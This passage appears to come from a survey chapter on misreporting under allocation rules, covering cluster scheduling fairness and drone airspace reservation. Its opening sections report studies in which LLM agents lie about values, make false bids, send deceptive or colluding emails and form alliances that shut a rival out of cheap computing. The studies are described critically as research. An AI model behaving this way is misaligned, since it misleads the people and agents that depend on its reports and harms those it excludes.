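In the most informative test, Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition by putting the newcomer alone in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other, while still letting the two sides communicate. Being able to send messages then made no difference to either side's reward. Random errors would not depend on whether the agents shared cells, so the false messages in the main experiments were strategic, in the sense that training had selected them because they increased the sender's reward.

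When the teammates resumed training, they recovered nearly all of their loss, and the newcomer did worse than if it had never been able to send a message. This result is encouraging for systems whose receivers keep learning, but a default rule usually resembles the frozen team more than the retrained one. Blumenkamp and Prorok also left the case where both sides train at once to future work.

### Language models that know the true values

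The newcomer needed millions of training steps to learn its false messages, but language models can produce false reports at the first attempt. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for two simulated drones that explore a grid. In each round, a coordinator sends the first drone four cells with their true values, from −1 for a hazard to 2 for the best cells. The first drone passes the list to the second, which has no other source of information. The second drone picks a cell, then the first picks from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's total first and their own score second.

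Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values that the first drone passed on were false, and the share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75% between runs. The most common changes were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. Suppose a round offers one cell worth 2 and one worth 1. If the first drone reports truthfully, its partner takes the 2 and leaves it the 1, but if it swaps the two values, it gets the 2 instead. The team gets 3 either way, so the swap serves the drone's second objective without reducing the team's total. In the run that Huang and colleagues print round by round, the first drone finished every round with a cell worth 2, and its partner with a cell worth 1.

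This pattern looks strategic, but the experiment does not show how many of the misreports were. Huang and colleagues count any mismatch as a misreport, and they ran no comparison in which the first drone had nothing to gain, so the rate of ordinary copying errors is unknown. At least one false value in the printed run is hard to explain by self-interest. The first drone reported a hazard as worth 1, which could have lost the team points and had no obvious benefit for the drone. Some of the true-or-false labels in that run also contradict the numbers beside them, so the exact count should be treated with some caution. Nobody told the drone to deceive, but it was instructed to care about its own score, and false reports carried no penalty.

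A contest for customers is closer to a rule that ranks agents by their claims. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios for *Evolving Deception* in which two language-model agents bid for a job. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and delivery times. The client, also a language model, chooses a winner based only on the bidders' statements. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements.

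After a session, a bidder learns whether it won, receives the client's feedback and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues allowed only one revision, and only one of the two bidders made it. The table shows their results when the prompt asked the bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client but did not mention deception.

| Bidder | Sessions with a falsehood, before → after | Sessions won, before → after |
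|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 6% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 4% → 36% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 10% → 40% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 94% | 8% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 2% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 4% → 20% |

The first column shows that models misreported without being told to in at least 84% of sessions, before they had received any feedback. Because the rates were already high, they could not increase much, and they rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points after feedback.

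The jump in wins is more striking but harder to trust. The client has to pick one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in sessions with several rounds of debate. But the "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder makes a single statement, where the rates add up to at most 16%. Ying and colleagues do not explain this shortfall. Their procedure for revising instructions uses five-round sessions, so some of the apparent gain may come from the change of format.

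Honesty did better in a smaller trial, with three models and ten scenarios, than the paper's headline result suggests. When Ying and colleagues advised the bidders to compete honestly, Gemini won every session. Even then, about 40% of Gemini's and Kimi's turns contained a falsehood. The advice also transferred less well to new scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of its sessions when advised to be honest and all of them when advised to deceive.

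GPT-4o plays the client and, separately, the auditor that compares each statement with the bidder's profile, so any blind spot in the model could affect both the wins and the count of falsehoods. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them. They also agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The count also depends on what the auditor treats as a falsehood. If the expensive developer offers to build the shop for $5,000, the auditor would probably record a false claim about its costs, but the developer might just be offering to work at a loss.

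Bidders had their real figures in the prompt, so ignorance can't explain the false claims. Ying and colleagues also read the reflections that models wrote between sessions. Without any advice on honesty, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When the models assessed their own statements, they flagged every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. After advice to deceive, Gemini flagged only 67% of the statements marked as deceptive and Qwen 70%. But all of these observations come from sessions whose prompt permitted deception, so they are weak evidence about why models made false claims when the prompt didn't mention deception.

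### False claims with no clear motive

Strategy is much harder to establish when agents do more than make a single pitch. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails from 20 runs of a simulation in which language-model agents, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents buy stock, set prices, trade with one another and write to competitors. Each agent's score is its own profit, and its instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or collusion.

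The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. About two-thirds of these emails contained a false factual claim. Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run were more likely to send a misaligned email, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). For an agent whose emails would otherwise be misaligned 12.6% of the time, that odds ratio corresponds to a rate of about 19%.

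An agent with low stock depends on others for supplies, so it has a reason to overstate its need or its reliability. It may also be busier and less careful. Li and colleagues write that they cannot separate these two explanations with their data, and they don't claim that low stock causes misaligned emails. The odds ratio for low stock fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when they replaced the language model that classified the emails with two others, and to 1.10 when they counted only emails that all three models had flagged. All three estimates are compatible with no effect. A more robust association was that agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor were more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65).

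The agents' written reasoning shows little sign of deliberate lying about facts. A second classifier checked the reasoning that preceded 218 flagged emails for explicit misaligned intent and found it in 33 cases, mostly proposals to collude. It found no such intent behind the 131 of these emails that contained false factual claims, and the two replacement classifiers found only four and five cases in similar sets. Li and colleagues could see only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. They also found 69 emails that looked harmless but whose reasoning showed the agent knowingly misrepresenting something.

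Most of the false claims concerned past events, especially payments and deliveries of products. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in its bank records, and in 73% of these cases it had opened the records within the previous simulated day. Claims made directly after a relevant check were false 44% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, although the difference was not statistically clear after adjusting for the type of claim and the model. Agents may check more often when a situation is already confusing. A default rule that relies on agents' accounts of what they have received or paid would face many errors of this kind, and changing the payoffs might do little to reduce them, so it is better to take such facts from the ledger.

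One result from Li and colleagues counts against pure confusion as the explanation for the misaligned emails. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises of transfers they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of those in neutral ones, so the senders of misaligned emails were able to act on what they had written.

### Truthfulness under rules that reward it

A strategyproof rule gives a sharper test, because any misreport under it must come from a mistake, even if the agent was trying to gain an advantage.

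*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares rules of this kind with manipulable ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played five applicants competing for places at five companies, high schools or nurseries. Each applicant received its true ranking of the places, a description of the rule and everyone else's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible. It then submitted a ranking. The researchers ran every combination of rule, setting and preferences 100 times, and counted a report as truthful only if it matched the true ranking exactly.

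| Rule | How it works | Strategyproof for applicants? | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold the best application so far and can drop it for a better one | Yes | 95% on average in two sets of preferences |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade places at which they have priority | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
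| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Reruns deferred acceptance without applications that only block others | No | 87% on average in the same two sets |
| Boston | Each round of acceptances is final | No | Lowest of the five |

The models respond to incentives, since they were most truthful under two strategyproof rules and least truthful under the Boston rule, where an applicant that fails to get a popular first choice can lose its second choice too. They were also more truthful than people. In an experiment with human participants, about 55% reported truthfully under deferred acceptance and about 70% under the efficiency-adjusted version.

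But strategyproofness alone doesn't predict how truthfully the models reported. Gemini was generally less truthful under top trading cycles, where a false ranking cannot help, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where it sometimes can. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. It was also less truthful under several rules when the prompt described a labour market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the problem was formally the same.

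Most of the misreports that helped the models came under the Boston rule, which is consistent with a deliberate strategy. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreports often backfired. The researchers could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rule or overthought the problem, and the same doubt applies to Gemini's misreports under top trading cycles.

The models may have reported truthfully so often partly because they had read about the matching rule in textbooks. Their reasoning sometimes named the rule and its best strategy, although the prompts gave neither. An operator who writes a new strategyproof rule for robots or computing jobs can't rely on models having read about it. Listing the payoffs, as in the web-search experiment, may work instead.

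Two related models can behave very differently under the same well-known rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid version of Vickrey's second-price auction in which three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Over 30 trials with each model, the winning agent bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100.

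These errors made no difference to the result. With the runner-up at 65, every bid between 75 and 100 wins at the same price, and the right agent won in all 60 trials. The bids fell on both sides of the true value and averaged less than one unit below it. An agent trying to save money would bid low consistently, so imprecision is a more likely explanation than strategy. The same errors would matter against closer rivals. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival at 80 and forgo a gain of 10, and a bid of 100 would beat a rival at 95 at a loss of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that an operator who tracked only the winners would have seen no difference between the two models.

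### Alliances in a queue for cheap computing

Strategyproofness covers agents that act alone, and language models don't always act alone. In another test by Huang and colleagues, three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for a single graphics processor. Each has a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each and later hours cost $150 each. Every agent starts with $180, exactly enough for a first stage at the lower price, and earns $500 for completing that stage. When an agent finishes a stage, it can move one other agent to the front of the queue while it goes to the back, but it cannot buy a better place for itself. The move is free or costs $80, depending on the version of the test.

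In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage, and each time it moved C ahead of B. Moving B would have changed nothing, because B was already next. In some logs A gave its reason as "Creating an ally", and in others it noted that the move would unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself. In four trials, C in turn moved A ahead of B. When the option was free, the processor typically ran A, C, A, then C, which used up all 20 cheap hours. B then had $180 to pay for a first stage that cost $900.

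Huang and colleagues treat this as a monopoly, and for B it was. But the plain queue would have been worse in one respect, because no agent would have finished its job. Three first stages take 18 hours, which leaves too little time at the low price for any second stage. At the high price, a second stage costs $600, and each agent has only $500. The alliance completed two of the three jobs by sacrificing the third.

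The $80 fee weakened the alliance without helping B. A and C still cooperated long enough for A to finish both stages, but A then had no reason to pay for C's second turn. B moved to the front of the queue with a six-hour stage to run and only four cheap hours left. One job was complete instead of two. This no longer counts as a monopoly under Huang and colleagues' definition, which requires a group to take the entire cheap period.

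A flat fee does not depend on how much harm a move does. When C jumped ahead of B, B lost the chance of a $500 reward, which is far more than $80. A pivot payment would charge C for that loss, but the scheduler would need to know how much B stood to lose, and in most queues it would have to ask B.

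## Computing clusters that allocate by stated demand

The scheduler in that queue would have had to ask B how much it stood to lose. Operators of real computing clusters, which are pools of machines that many users share, mostly ask a simpler question, which is how many processors and how much memory each task needs. Before a task runs, only its owner can know this, and often the owner doesn't. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* points out that a task's resource use varies over time and with its input, and that many users write jobs with software that hides such details. Operators expect users to request enough for the task's peak, so users often keep the default or pick a cautious estimate. These requests are misreports, even though the users aren't trying to get ahead of anyone.

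With a single resource, a simple rule called max-min fairness works well despite such reports. It offers every user an equal share and divides whatever some users don't want among the rest. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. The first user could get 33% by asking for more, but has no use for the extra. The other two can't get more than 40% by raising their requests.

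Real jobs need several resources at once, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) plots a month of tasks from a 2,000-machine cluster at Facebook. Most tasks needed mainly processors, but some needed mainly memory. The usual schedulers of the time divided each machine into slots, fixed bundles of processors and memory, and applied max-min fairness to the number of slots. A task that needs less than its slot wastes the remainder, and a task that needs more can slow down the whole machine.

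### Quotas and busy-loops

In their conference talk on *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi and colleagues give two real examples of users gaming a scheduler. In the first, a cloud provider had separate quotas for map slots, which run tasks that each process a piece of the data, and reduce slots, which run tasks that combine the results. Some users found out that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the reduce slots. In the second, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for instance 80% of the time. Users ran busy-loops, which occupy a processor without doing anything useful, to raise their utilization.

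The talk names neither company and gives no figures for how many users did this or what losses resulted. It is evidence that such gaming happens, but not of how common it is.

At the cloud provider, the type of slot served as a statement about the work, and that statement was false. At the search company, the processors really were busy, so the measurement was accurate and an audit would have found nothing wrong, as with the robots that let their batteries run down. Neither case involved an inflated number on a request form.

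Schedulers that try to keep every machine full also reward false claims. Suppose two users share 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and each needs 1 processor and 2 GB per task. Memory limits them to 50 tasks in total, which leaves half the processors idle. If one user claims 2 processors per task, 50 of its tasks would appear to fill the cluster, so the scheduler favours that user over the honest one, even though half the processors would still be idle.

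### Equalising each user's largest share

Ghodsi and colleagues propose dominant resource fairness, a rule that extends max-min fairness to several resources. The scheduler calculates what fraction of the cluster's supply of each resource each user receives. The largest of these fractions is the user's dominant share. The scheduler then makes all the dominant shares equal and as large as the cluster allows.

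Take a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. User A needs 1 processor and 4 GB per task, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. User B needs 3 processors and 1 GB per task, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares require

2x/9 = y/3, and therefore y = 2x/3.

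Together the tasks use x + 3y = 3x processors, so the nine processors run out when x = 3. A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2. Each user then has two-thirds of its dominant resource, and 4 GB of memory is left over. A scheduler can reach this result one task at a time by always serving the user with the smallest dominant share.

Now suppose A claims to need 6 GB per task. Each of its tasks appears to take 1/3 of the memory, just as each of B's takes 1/3 of the processors, so both users get the same number of tasks, x. The 9 processors limit them to x + 3x = 9, so x is 2.25. A receives more memory than before (13.5 GB instead of 12) but 2.25 processors instead of 3. Each of its tasks still needs a whole processor, so A can run three-quarters of a task less than before. The table shows the results of this claim and three others, assuming that the scheduler holds A to its allocation.

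| A's claim per task | What A receives | Tasks A can run | Tasks B can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 processors, 13.5 GB | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 2 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 | 2 |

No other claim would help A either. To run more than 3 tasks, A would need more than 3 processors and more than 12 GB, so its dominant share would exceed two-thirds. B's share would have to rise to match, so B would need more than 6 processors, and together they would need more than the cluster's 9. The same argument works for any number of users whose tasks all need some of every resource.

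### Why this works without payments

An earlier proof showed that a free rule can be strategyproof only if it ignores the agents' claims, but that proof assumed that every agent wants the same thing, whatever its private state. Here A and B want different mixtures of resources, and a false claim gets A a mixture that it cannot fully use. The rule relies only on this difference. A gets the same allocation if it doubles both figures (last row of the table), because only the proportions matter.

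Dominant resource fairness also doesn't account for urgency. A user with a deadline tonight gets the same dominant share as a user with a month to spare, unless the operator gives one of them more weight. The rule leads users to report truthfully what kind of resources they need, but it doesn't determine who needs them most, which is a harder problem.

Strategyproofness does remove the reward for waste. Some schedulers measure what tasks consume instead of relying on stated demands, and a user could inflate those measurements with busy-loops. If A wasted a second processor in every task this way, it would run 2.25 tasks instead of 3, as the fourth row of the table shows. The result is the same if A honestly overestimates its needs out of caution. In both cases B also loses half a task, which strategyproofness doesn't prevent, since it only guarantees that A can't gain from a misreport.

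Using prices does not always remove the incentive to misreport. Economists often recommend giving every user an equal part of each resource and letting them trade in a competitive market. With truthful claims, A would run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, with nothing left over. But Ghodsi and colleagues show that B can gain in this market by claiming 2 GB per task instead of 1. B then runs 1.8 tasks and A only 3.6. Under dominant resource fairness, the same claim would not change either user's number of tasks. When users are honest, the market gets more work out of the cluster than dominant resource fairness does, but it gives B a reason to misreport. In a market this small, B's claim shifts the prices B faces, whereas the critical value at the hospital door did not depend on the winner's report.

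### What the rule assumes

The proof assumes that tasks use resources in fixed proportions and that users get no value from a surplus. When A claims 6 GB, it gets 4.5 GB that its tasks don't need. If A can use that memory for something else, such as caching data, the claim may benefit A. A runs 0.75 fewer tasks as a result of the claim, so it comes out ahead if each spare gigabyte is worth more than a sixth of a task.

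The proof also assumes that tasks are divisible. If only whole tasks can run, the false claim hurts A even more in this example, because a third task at the claimed 6 GB does not fit into the remaining 4 GB, so A runs only two. Rounding could have a different effect in other cases.

A more practical problem is that the rule treats the cluster as one big machine. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, split the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. A can then run only one task on each server, not the 3 in total that the rule assigns it. Real clusters are at least as uneven, and the Google cluster in their paper had ten server types. Their extension equalises users' dominant shares across the whole pool while accounting for which tasks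 fit on each server. Unlike the critical-value payment in the hospital case, it also withstands collusion, so no group of users can run more tasks by jointly claiming resources they don't need.

### When demand changes over time

Dominant resource fairness does not account for past use, so a user who hasn't used the cluster all week has no better claim on Friday than one who used it heavily every day. Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that it guarantees fairness only while users' demands stay the same. Their extension, Stateful Dominant Resource Fairness, takes past use into account.

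A planner who serves agents one after another has a further problem, because whatever earlier agents take is unavailable to later ones. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* studies this problem for a single resource, without payments. Its examples come from nonprofit supply rather than computing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and had to rely on what hospitals and clinics said they needed. A scheduler that hands out a fixed budget of machine-hours faces a similar problem.

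In the model, the planner visits each agent once and announces how the allocation will depend on the request. An agent gains from every unit up to its true need and loses from every unit beyond it, for example through storage or waste. The paper proves that every truthful rule without lotteries then amounts to a menu. The planner decides which amounts are available, and each agent gets the one it would choose if its reported need were true. A false report can only get the agent another amount on the same menu, which it likes no better.

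The simplest menu contains every amount up to a cap. If the cap is 10, an agent that needs 6 gets 6, and exaggerating would only bring it units it has to dispose of. An agent that needs 15 gets 10, even if it exaggerates. For two agents, the paper proves that a cap is the best truthful rule if the first agent's loss from a surplus is small enough.

When surplus units reduce an agent's payoff sharply, the planner can sometimes score higher by leaving a gap in the menu than by setting a cap. In one example with a stock of 0.45, each surplus unit lowers the first agent's payoff by ten times as much as a needed unit raises it. The planner offers this agent any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176. An agent that needs 0.15 takes 0.071 rather than 0.176, which leaves more for the second agent. The planner's score, which depends on the fraction of each agent's need that it meets, is about 0.37,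 compared with 0.35 under the best cap.

A simulation covered three agents in 1,440 combinations of stock, demand pattern and surplus cost. The planner used the rule that works best when agents are honest. When the agents instead reported whatever served them best, the planner's score fell by an average of 36.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 if the stock covered 40% of expected demand, and by 34.0 points if it covered 60%.

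The best truthful rule recovered part of this loss. With a low surplus cost, it beat the naive rule by an average of 12.0 points when needs varied least and by 7.9 points when they varied most. With the highest surplus cost and the most variable needs, the gain was 8.5 points. These gains can't be compared directly with the 36.4-point loss to judge how much of it is permanent, because they are averages over all stock levels, including very low and very high ones, where exaggeration does less harm and there is less to recover.

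Two of the model's assumptions fit clusters poorly: that the planner knows how needs are distributed, and that a surplus leaves the agent worse off. On many clusters, users lose nothing by reserving memory they don't use. A cap still gives them no reason to exaggerate or to be accurate, so a cautious user will ask for the full amount the cap allows.

Random noise can also discourage misreporting without payments when agents report their state repeatedly. *Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy* (Hale and Egerstedt, 2015) describes a system in which a central computer collects the agents' reports and sends back figures that steer each agent's next step. The computer adds enough noise to these figures that no agent's reports have much influence on its own costs. This limits but does not eliminate what an agent can gain by misreporting,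 so the scheme is only approximately truthful.

### A learned rule that stays strategyproof

Whether a cluster should accept a job now depends on which jobs might arrive later, and machine learning can detect patterns in those arrivals. Dehghan and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which jobs to accept, and its structure keeps it monotone throughout training.

The network's weights are constrained so that a higher reported value can only push towards accepting a job, and a longer reported duration or larger resource demand only towards rejecting it. The network combines the results through smoothed maximum and minimum functions, neither of which can reverse an ordering. The weights on the time and the current state of the machines aren't constrained this way, because owners don't report those.

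The price of an accepted job is its critical value, which the system has to search for because no formula gives it for such a network. The system tests the midpoint of the permitted range, keeps the half in which the decision switches from reject to accept, and repeats until the remaining range is at most a millionth of a unit wide. It sets the price at the upper end of that range plus a tiny surcharge, which stops rounding errors from making a larger job cheaper than a smaller one. In the main test, where jobs are worth 6 or 24 units, the search error and the surcharge together add at most about 0.00002 units. The search doesn't use the owner's reported value, so that value cannot affect the price.

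The main test has four resources in two pairs. Valuable jobs need both resources of a pair at once. Low-value jobs need only one resource but hold it for twice as long. A low-value job should go ahead when the other resource in its pair is already busy, because it blocks nothing, but it may block a valuable job when the other resource is free. The closest earlier method, a linear rule, gives each resource one fixed weight for all jobs, and no set of fixed weights can make this decision correctly for both pairs.

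The table shows the value of completed jobs in this test and four others, as a percentage of the most that a planner who knew all future arrivals could achieve (or an upper bound on it).

| Test | New network | Linear rule | Best trained rule | First-come, first-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of resources | 97.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
| One resource, 20 time steps | 94.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 41.7 |
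| One resource, 100 time steps | 91.2 | 88.8 | 94.6 | 55.9 |
| Two resources, widely varying jobs | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 77.0 |
| Two resources, some jobs need both | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 74.1 |

The new network comes first only in the test whose pattern a linear rule cannot represent. Even there, a simple hand-written rule that checks whether the other resource is busy reached 97.3%, although the researchers tuned and scored that rule on the same episodes. The case for the network is strongest when a workload has such interactions and nobody has identified them.

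Training by trial and error took 23,255 seconds, or about six and a half hours, compared with 51 seconds for the linear rule. A network trained to copy the hand-written rule reached 97.5% after only 261 seconds, and one trained to copy a planner that used simulated future arrivals reached 97.3% after 386 seconds. The copied rule doesn't have to be strategyproof, because the finished network's structure and payments provide that guarantee.

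In the main test, the network charged users more than 94% of the value they got from their completed jobs, while the linear rule charged about a third. This may be just bookkeeping if departments of one company are paying each other, but outside customers would have little reason to stay.

Dehghan and colleagues also searched for profitable lies and found none for any monotone network at any stage of training, consistent with the proof. Two comparison networks lacked some or all of the constraints, and at the worst point in their training an owner could have gained by lying in 43% and 29% of the situations checked. By the end of training, the search found no profitable lies for these networks either, but the completely unconstrained one was accepting every job that fitted, at a price of zero, instead of choosing between jobs. The high figures therefore apply to networks that are still learning,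 and matter most to an operator who keeps training a network while it is in use.

The guarantee assumes that an owner who understates a job's duration or demands gets no value from the job and still has to pay. It also assumes that the system observes when each job arrives and that each owner submits only one job. Dehghan and colleagues leave strategic timing and repeated submissions to future work. On a shared cluster, however, users can often choose when to submit a job, and most submit more than one.

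## Drone airspace reservations and multi-robot path planning

Like cluster users, drone operators can choose when to submit requests and can submit several, and the usual rules for sharing airspace give them reasons to do both.

Drone traffic systems try to settle conflicts before take-off. An operator files the airspace a flight will use as a series of boxes, each with a start and an end time, and a service provider compares them with the boxes already on file. In the European Union's version, U-space, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires an operator to send its service provider an authorisation request before each flight. If two operators request the same box for the same time, the one that filed first gets it. According to *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025), special operations such as medical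 and police flights take priority over all other flights, which rank equally.

The operator makes the request, so the provider or an authority behind it would have to catch a false claim that a flight is medical. Operators of ordinary flights don't claim urgency. Their order depends on filing times, which the system can record for itself. Operators therefore can't misstate these times, although they can choose when to file.

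### Free reservations

Most proposals for drone traffic let operators reserve airspace for free and cancel later. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, argue that once airspace gets crowded, any strategic operator under such a rule should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can. An operator that reserves airspace for a flight it doesn't expect to make misreports its demand, but its later cancellation looks the same as an honest change of plan.

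Seuken and colleagues interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, but their argument is a prediction based on operators' incentives. Drone airspace was not congested when they wrote, so operators had little to gain by hoarding it.

Crewed aviation offers some evidence that operators respond to such rules. US authorities once allotted scarce arrival slots at airports purely by each flight's estimated time of arrival. Airlines reacted by no longer telling the Federal Aviation Administration about delays and cancellations, according to *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM* (Evans, Egorov and Munn, 2020). The authorities later let an airline use a delayed or cancelled flight's slot for another flight, which gave airlines a reason to report promptly.

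An operator might also reserve boxes larger than its drone needs. In *Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations*, an Airbus white paper, Sachs, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out that a bigger box lowers the risk of a drone straying outside it and can keep competitors out. This is their reply to the argument that the problem will correct itself because a bigger box overlaps with more flights and so requires more negotiation. They suggest basing box size on how accurately the drone can navigate and communicate, not on the operator's preference. They also discuss tying each reservation to a specific flight, which may require a monitoring service to confirm that the flights take place.

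Some regulators plan to watch for gaming and correct the rules afterwards. Seuken and colleagues doubt this will work, because manipulation can make the data look better. In many cities, parents have learned to put a school first if it is attractive and likely to accept their child. The records then show that most children get their first choice, even though many families never listed the school they wanted most. Drone records could look just as good if operators stopped requesting routes they expected to lose.

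The rule can also waste airspace even when everyone is honest. A surveyor who could fly at any time of day may book a slot weeks ahead and block an urgent delivery that needs the same route at that time. The provider never compares the value of the two flights, so it cannot move the surveyor by an hour to make room for the delivery.

### Who loses when the earlier filing wins

Evans and colleagues at Airbus simulated two parcel companies that deliver to the same area from warehouses 12 km apart. When two flights conflicted, the one filed later waited on the ground. One company always filed when it wanted to depart, and the other filed up to 30 minutes ahead. The researchers repeated the test with two air-taxi companies that shared seven landing sites. The table shows average delays when one company filed 30 minutes ahead, and the delay a company would have had with no rival.

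| Scenario (requests per hour from each company) | Files early | Files at departure | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels (250) | Just over 30 min | Over 1 h 45 min | About 6 min |
| Air taxis (250) | About 1 min | Over 20 min | 43 s |
| Parcels (25) | Under 9 s | Up to 9 s | Under 1 s |
| Air taxis (25) | Under 7 s | Up to 7 s | Under 1 s |

In moderate traffic of 100 parcel requests an hour, a company that filed with just a 15-minute head start flew almost as if no one else were using the airspace.

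Operators that learn of their flights at the last minute, such as food delivery services, are at a disadvantage. A company that inspects farmland can book well in advance and gain priority without saying anything false. Evans and colleagues set the filing times in their simulation, so it measures the benefit of filing early but not how many operators would do so, though they expect operators to file as early as they can.

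There is still a good case for keeping the rule. Aviation has long accepted it, and it makes sense where aircraft form a physical queue, since reordering them at the last minute can be dangerous. Competing service providers can apply it without a central authority and without knowing what any flight is worth, which removes the usual opportunity to exaggerate. Some of the people Seuken and colleagues interviewed consider it fair because everyone has the same chance to be first. In light traffic, the disadvantage is only a few seconds.

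Evans and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how early a filing can earn priority. Until a set time before departure, all ordinary requests would rank equally. After that, approved plans would be frozen and take priority over later requests. In their simulations, a limit of 250 seconds kept fairness at 0.95 or above on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 250-second limit depends heavily on how Evans and colleagues measured fairness. Their score is the geometric mean of the two companies' delay costs divided by the ordinary mean, so equal costs score 1, while costs of 1 and 4 score 2/2.5 = 0.8. They assume that costs grow with the square of the delay once it passes five minutes. Under that assumption, the busiest parcel scenario scores below 0.6 with a 30-minute head start. If cost is proportional to delay instead, the same scenario scores 0.85, and the quietest one, where delays last only seconds,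 scores 0.35. Some limit looks well justified, but the support for 250 seconds in particular is weak.

### Letting operators rank their own flights

A time limit leaves the provider with a pool of equal requests and no way to choose among them. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework* proposes that operators assign each ordinary flight to a priority class. The provider would decide shortly before take-off, when most competing requests have arrived. A flight would give way only to flights in its own class or a higher one, and within a class, the flight with the earlier take-off time would have priority.

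Without limits, selfish operators would put every flight in the top class, and the classes would no longer distinguish between flights, as when both robots at the hospital door report 10. The framework therefore requires tokens for each class. A token works once, for one class, and expires if the operator saves it for too long. It covers a fixed amount of airspace, measured in cubic metres multiplied by seconds. If a token covers one million of these units, reserving a box of 500,000 cubic metres would take 30 tokens for one minute and 60 for two, so operators have a reason to reserve no more than they need. Authorities could also require more tokens in busy places or at busy times.

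Service providers would need an extended version of ASTM F3548-21, the standard for exchanging flight plans, to handle the classes. Special operations would stay outside the scheme, so tokens would not help detect a false claim to be a medical flight.

The framework also leaves the authorities to decide how many tokens each operator gets. Seuken and colleagues explain why this is hard. A delivery company may make thousands of flights a day, while a hobbyist makes one a month. If the authorities hand out tokens by stated need, operators will overstate it. If they count past flights instead, operators will gain by making unnecessary ones, much as cluster users ran busy-loops to keep their machines. Counting flights also gives too few tokens to a wedding photographer, who flies rarely but needs each flight at an exact place and time.

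With money, there is no need to decide how many tokens to hand out. A fee that rises with the amount of space reserved discourages hoarding, and it could fall to almost nothing when the airspace is empty. Many interviewees worried that rich companies would buy up the best routes. Seuken and colleagues answer that a parcel company typically earns only cents per flight, so it has no reason to keep outbidding the photographer. This is convincing for companies that only want to deliver parcels, but less so for a company that reserves airspace to keep a rival out, which Seuken and colleagues also consider a risk.

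### Two robots at a crossing

Under a reservation system, operators plan their own routes and then compete to reserve them. A central planner can instead choose all the routes together, as many warehouses do for their robots. The planner then needs an estimate of how much each owner loses when a robot arrives late, and owners may overstate that loss.

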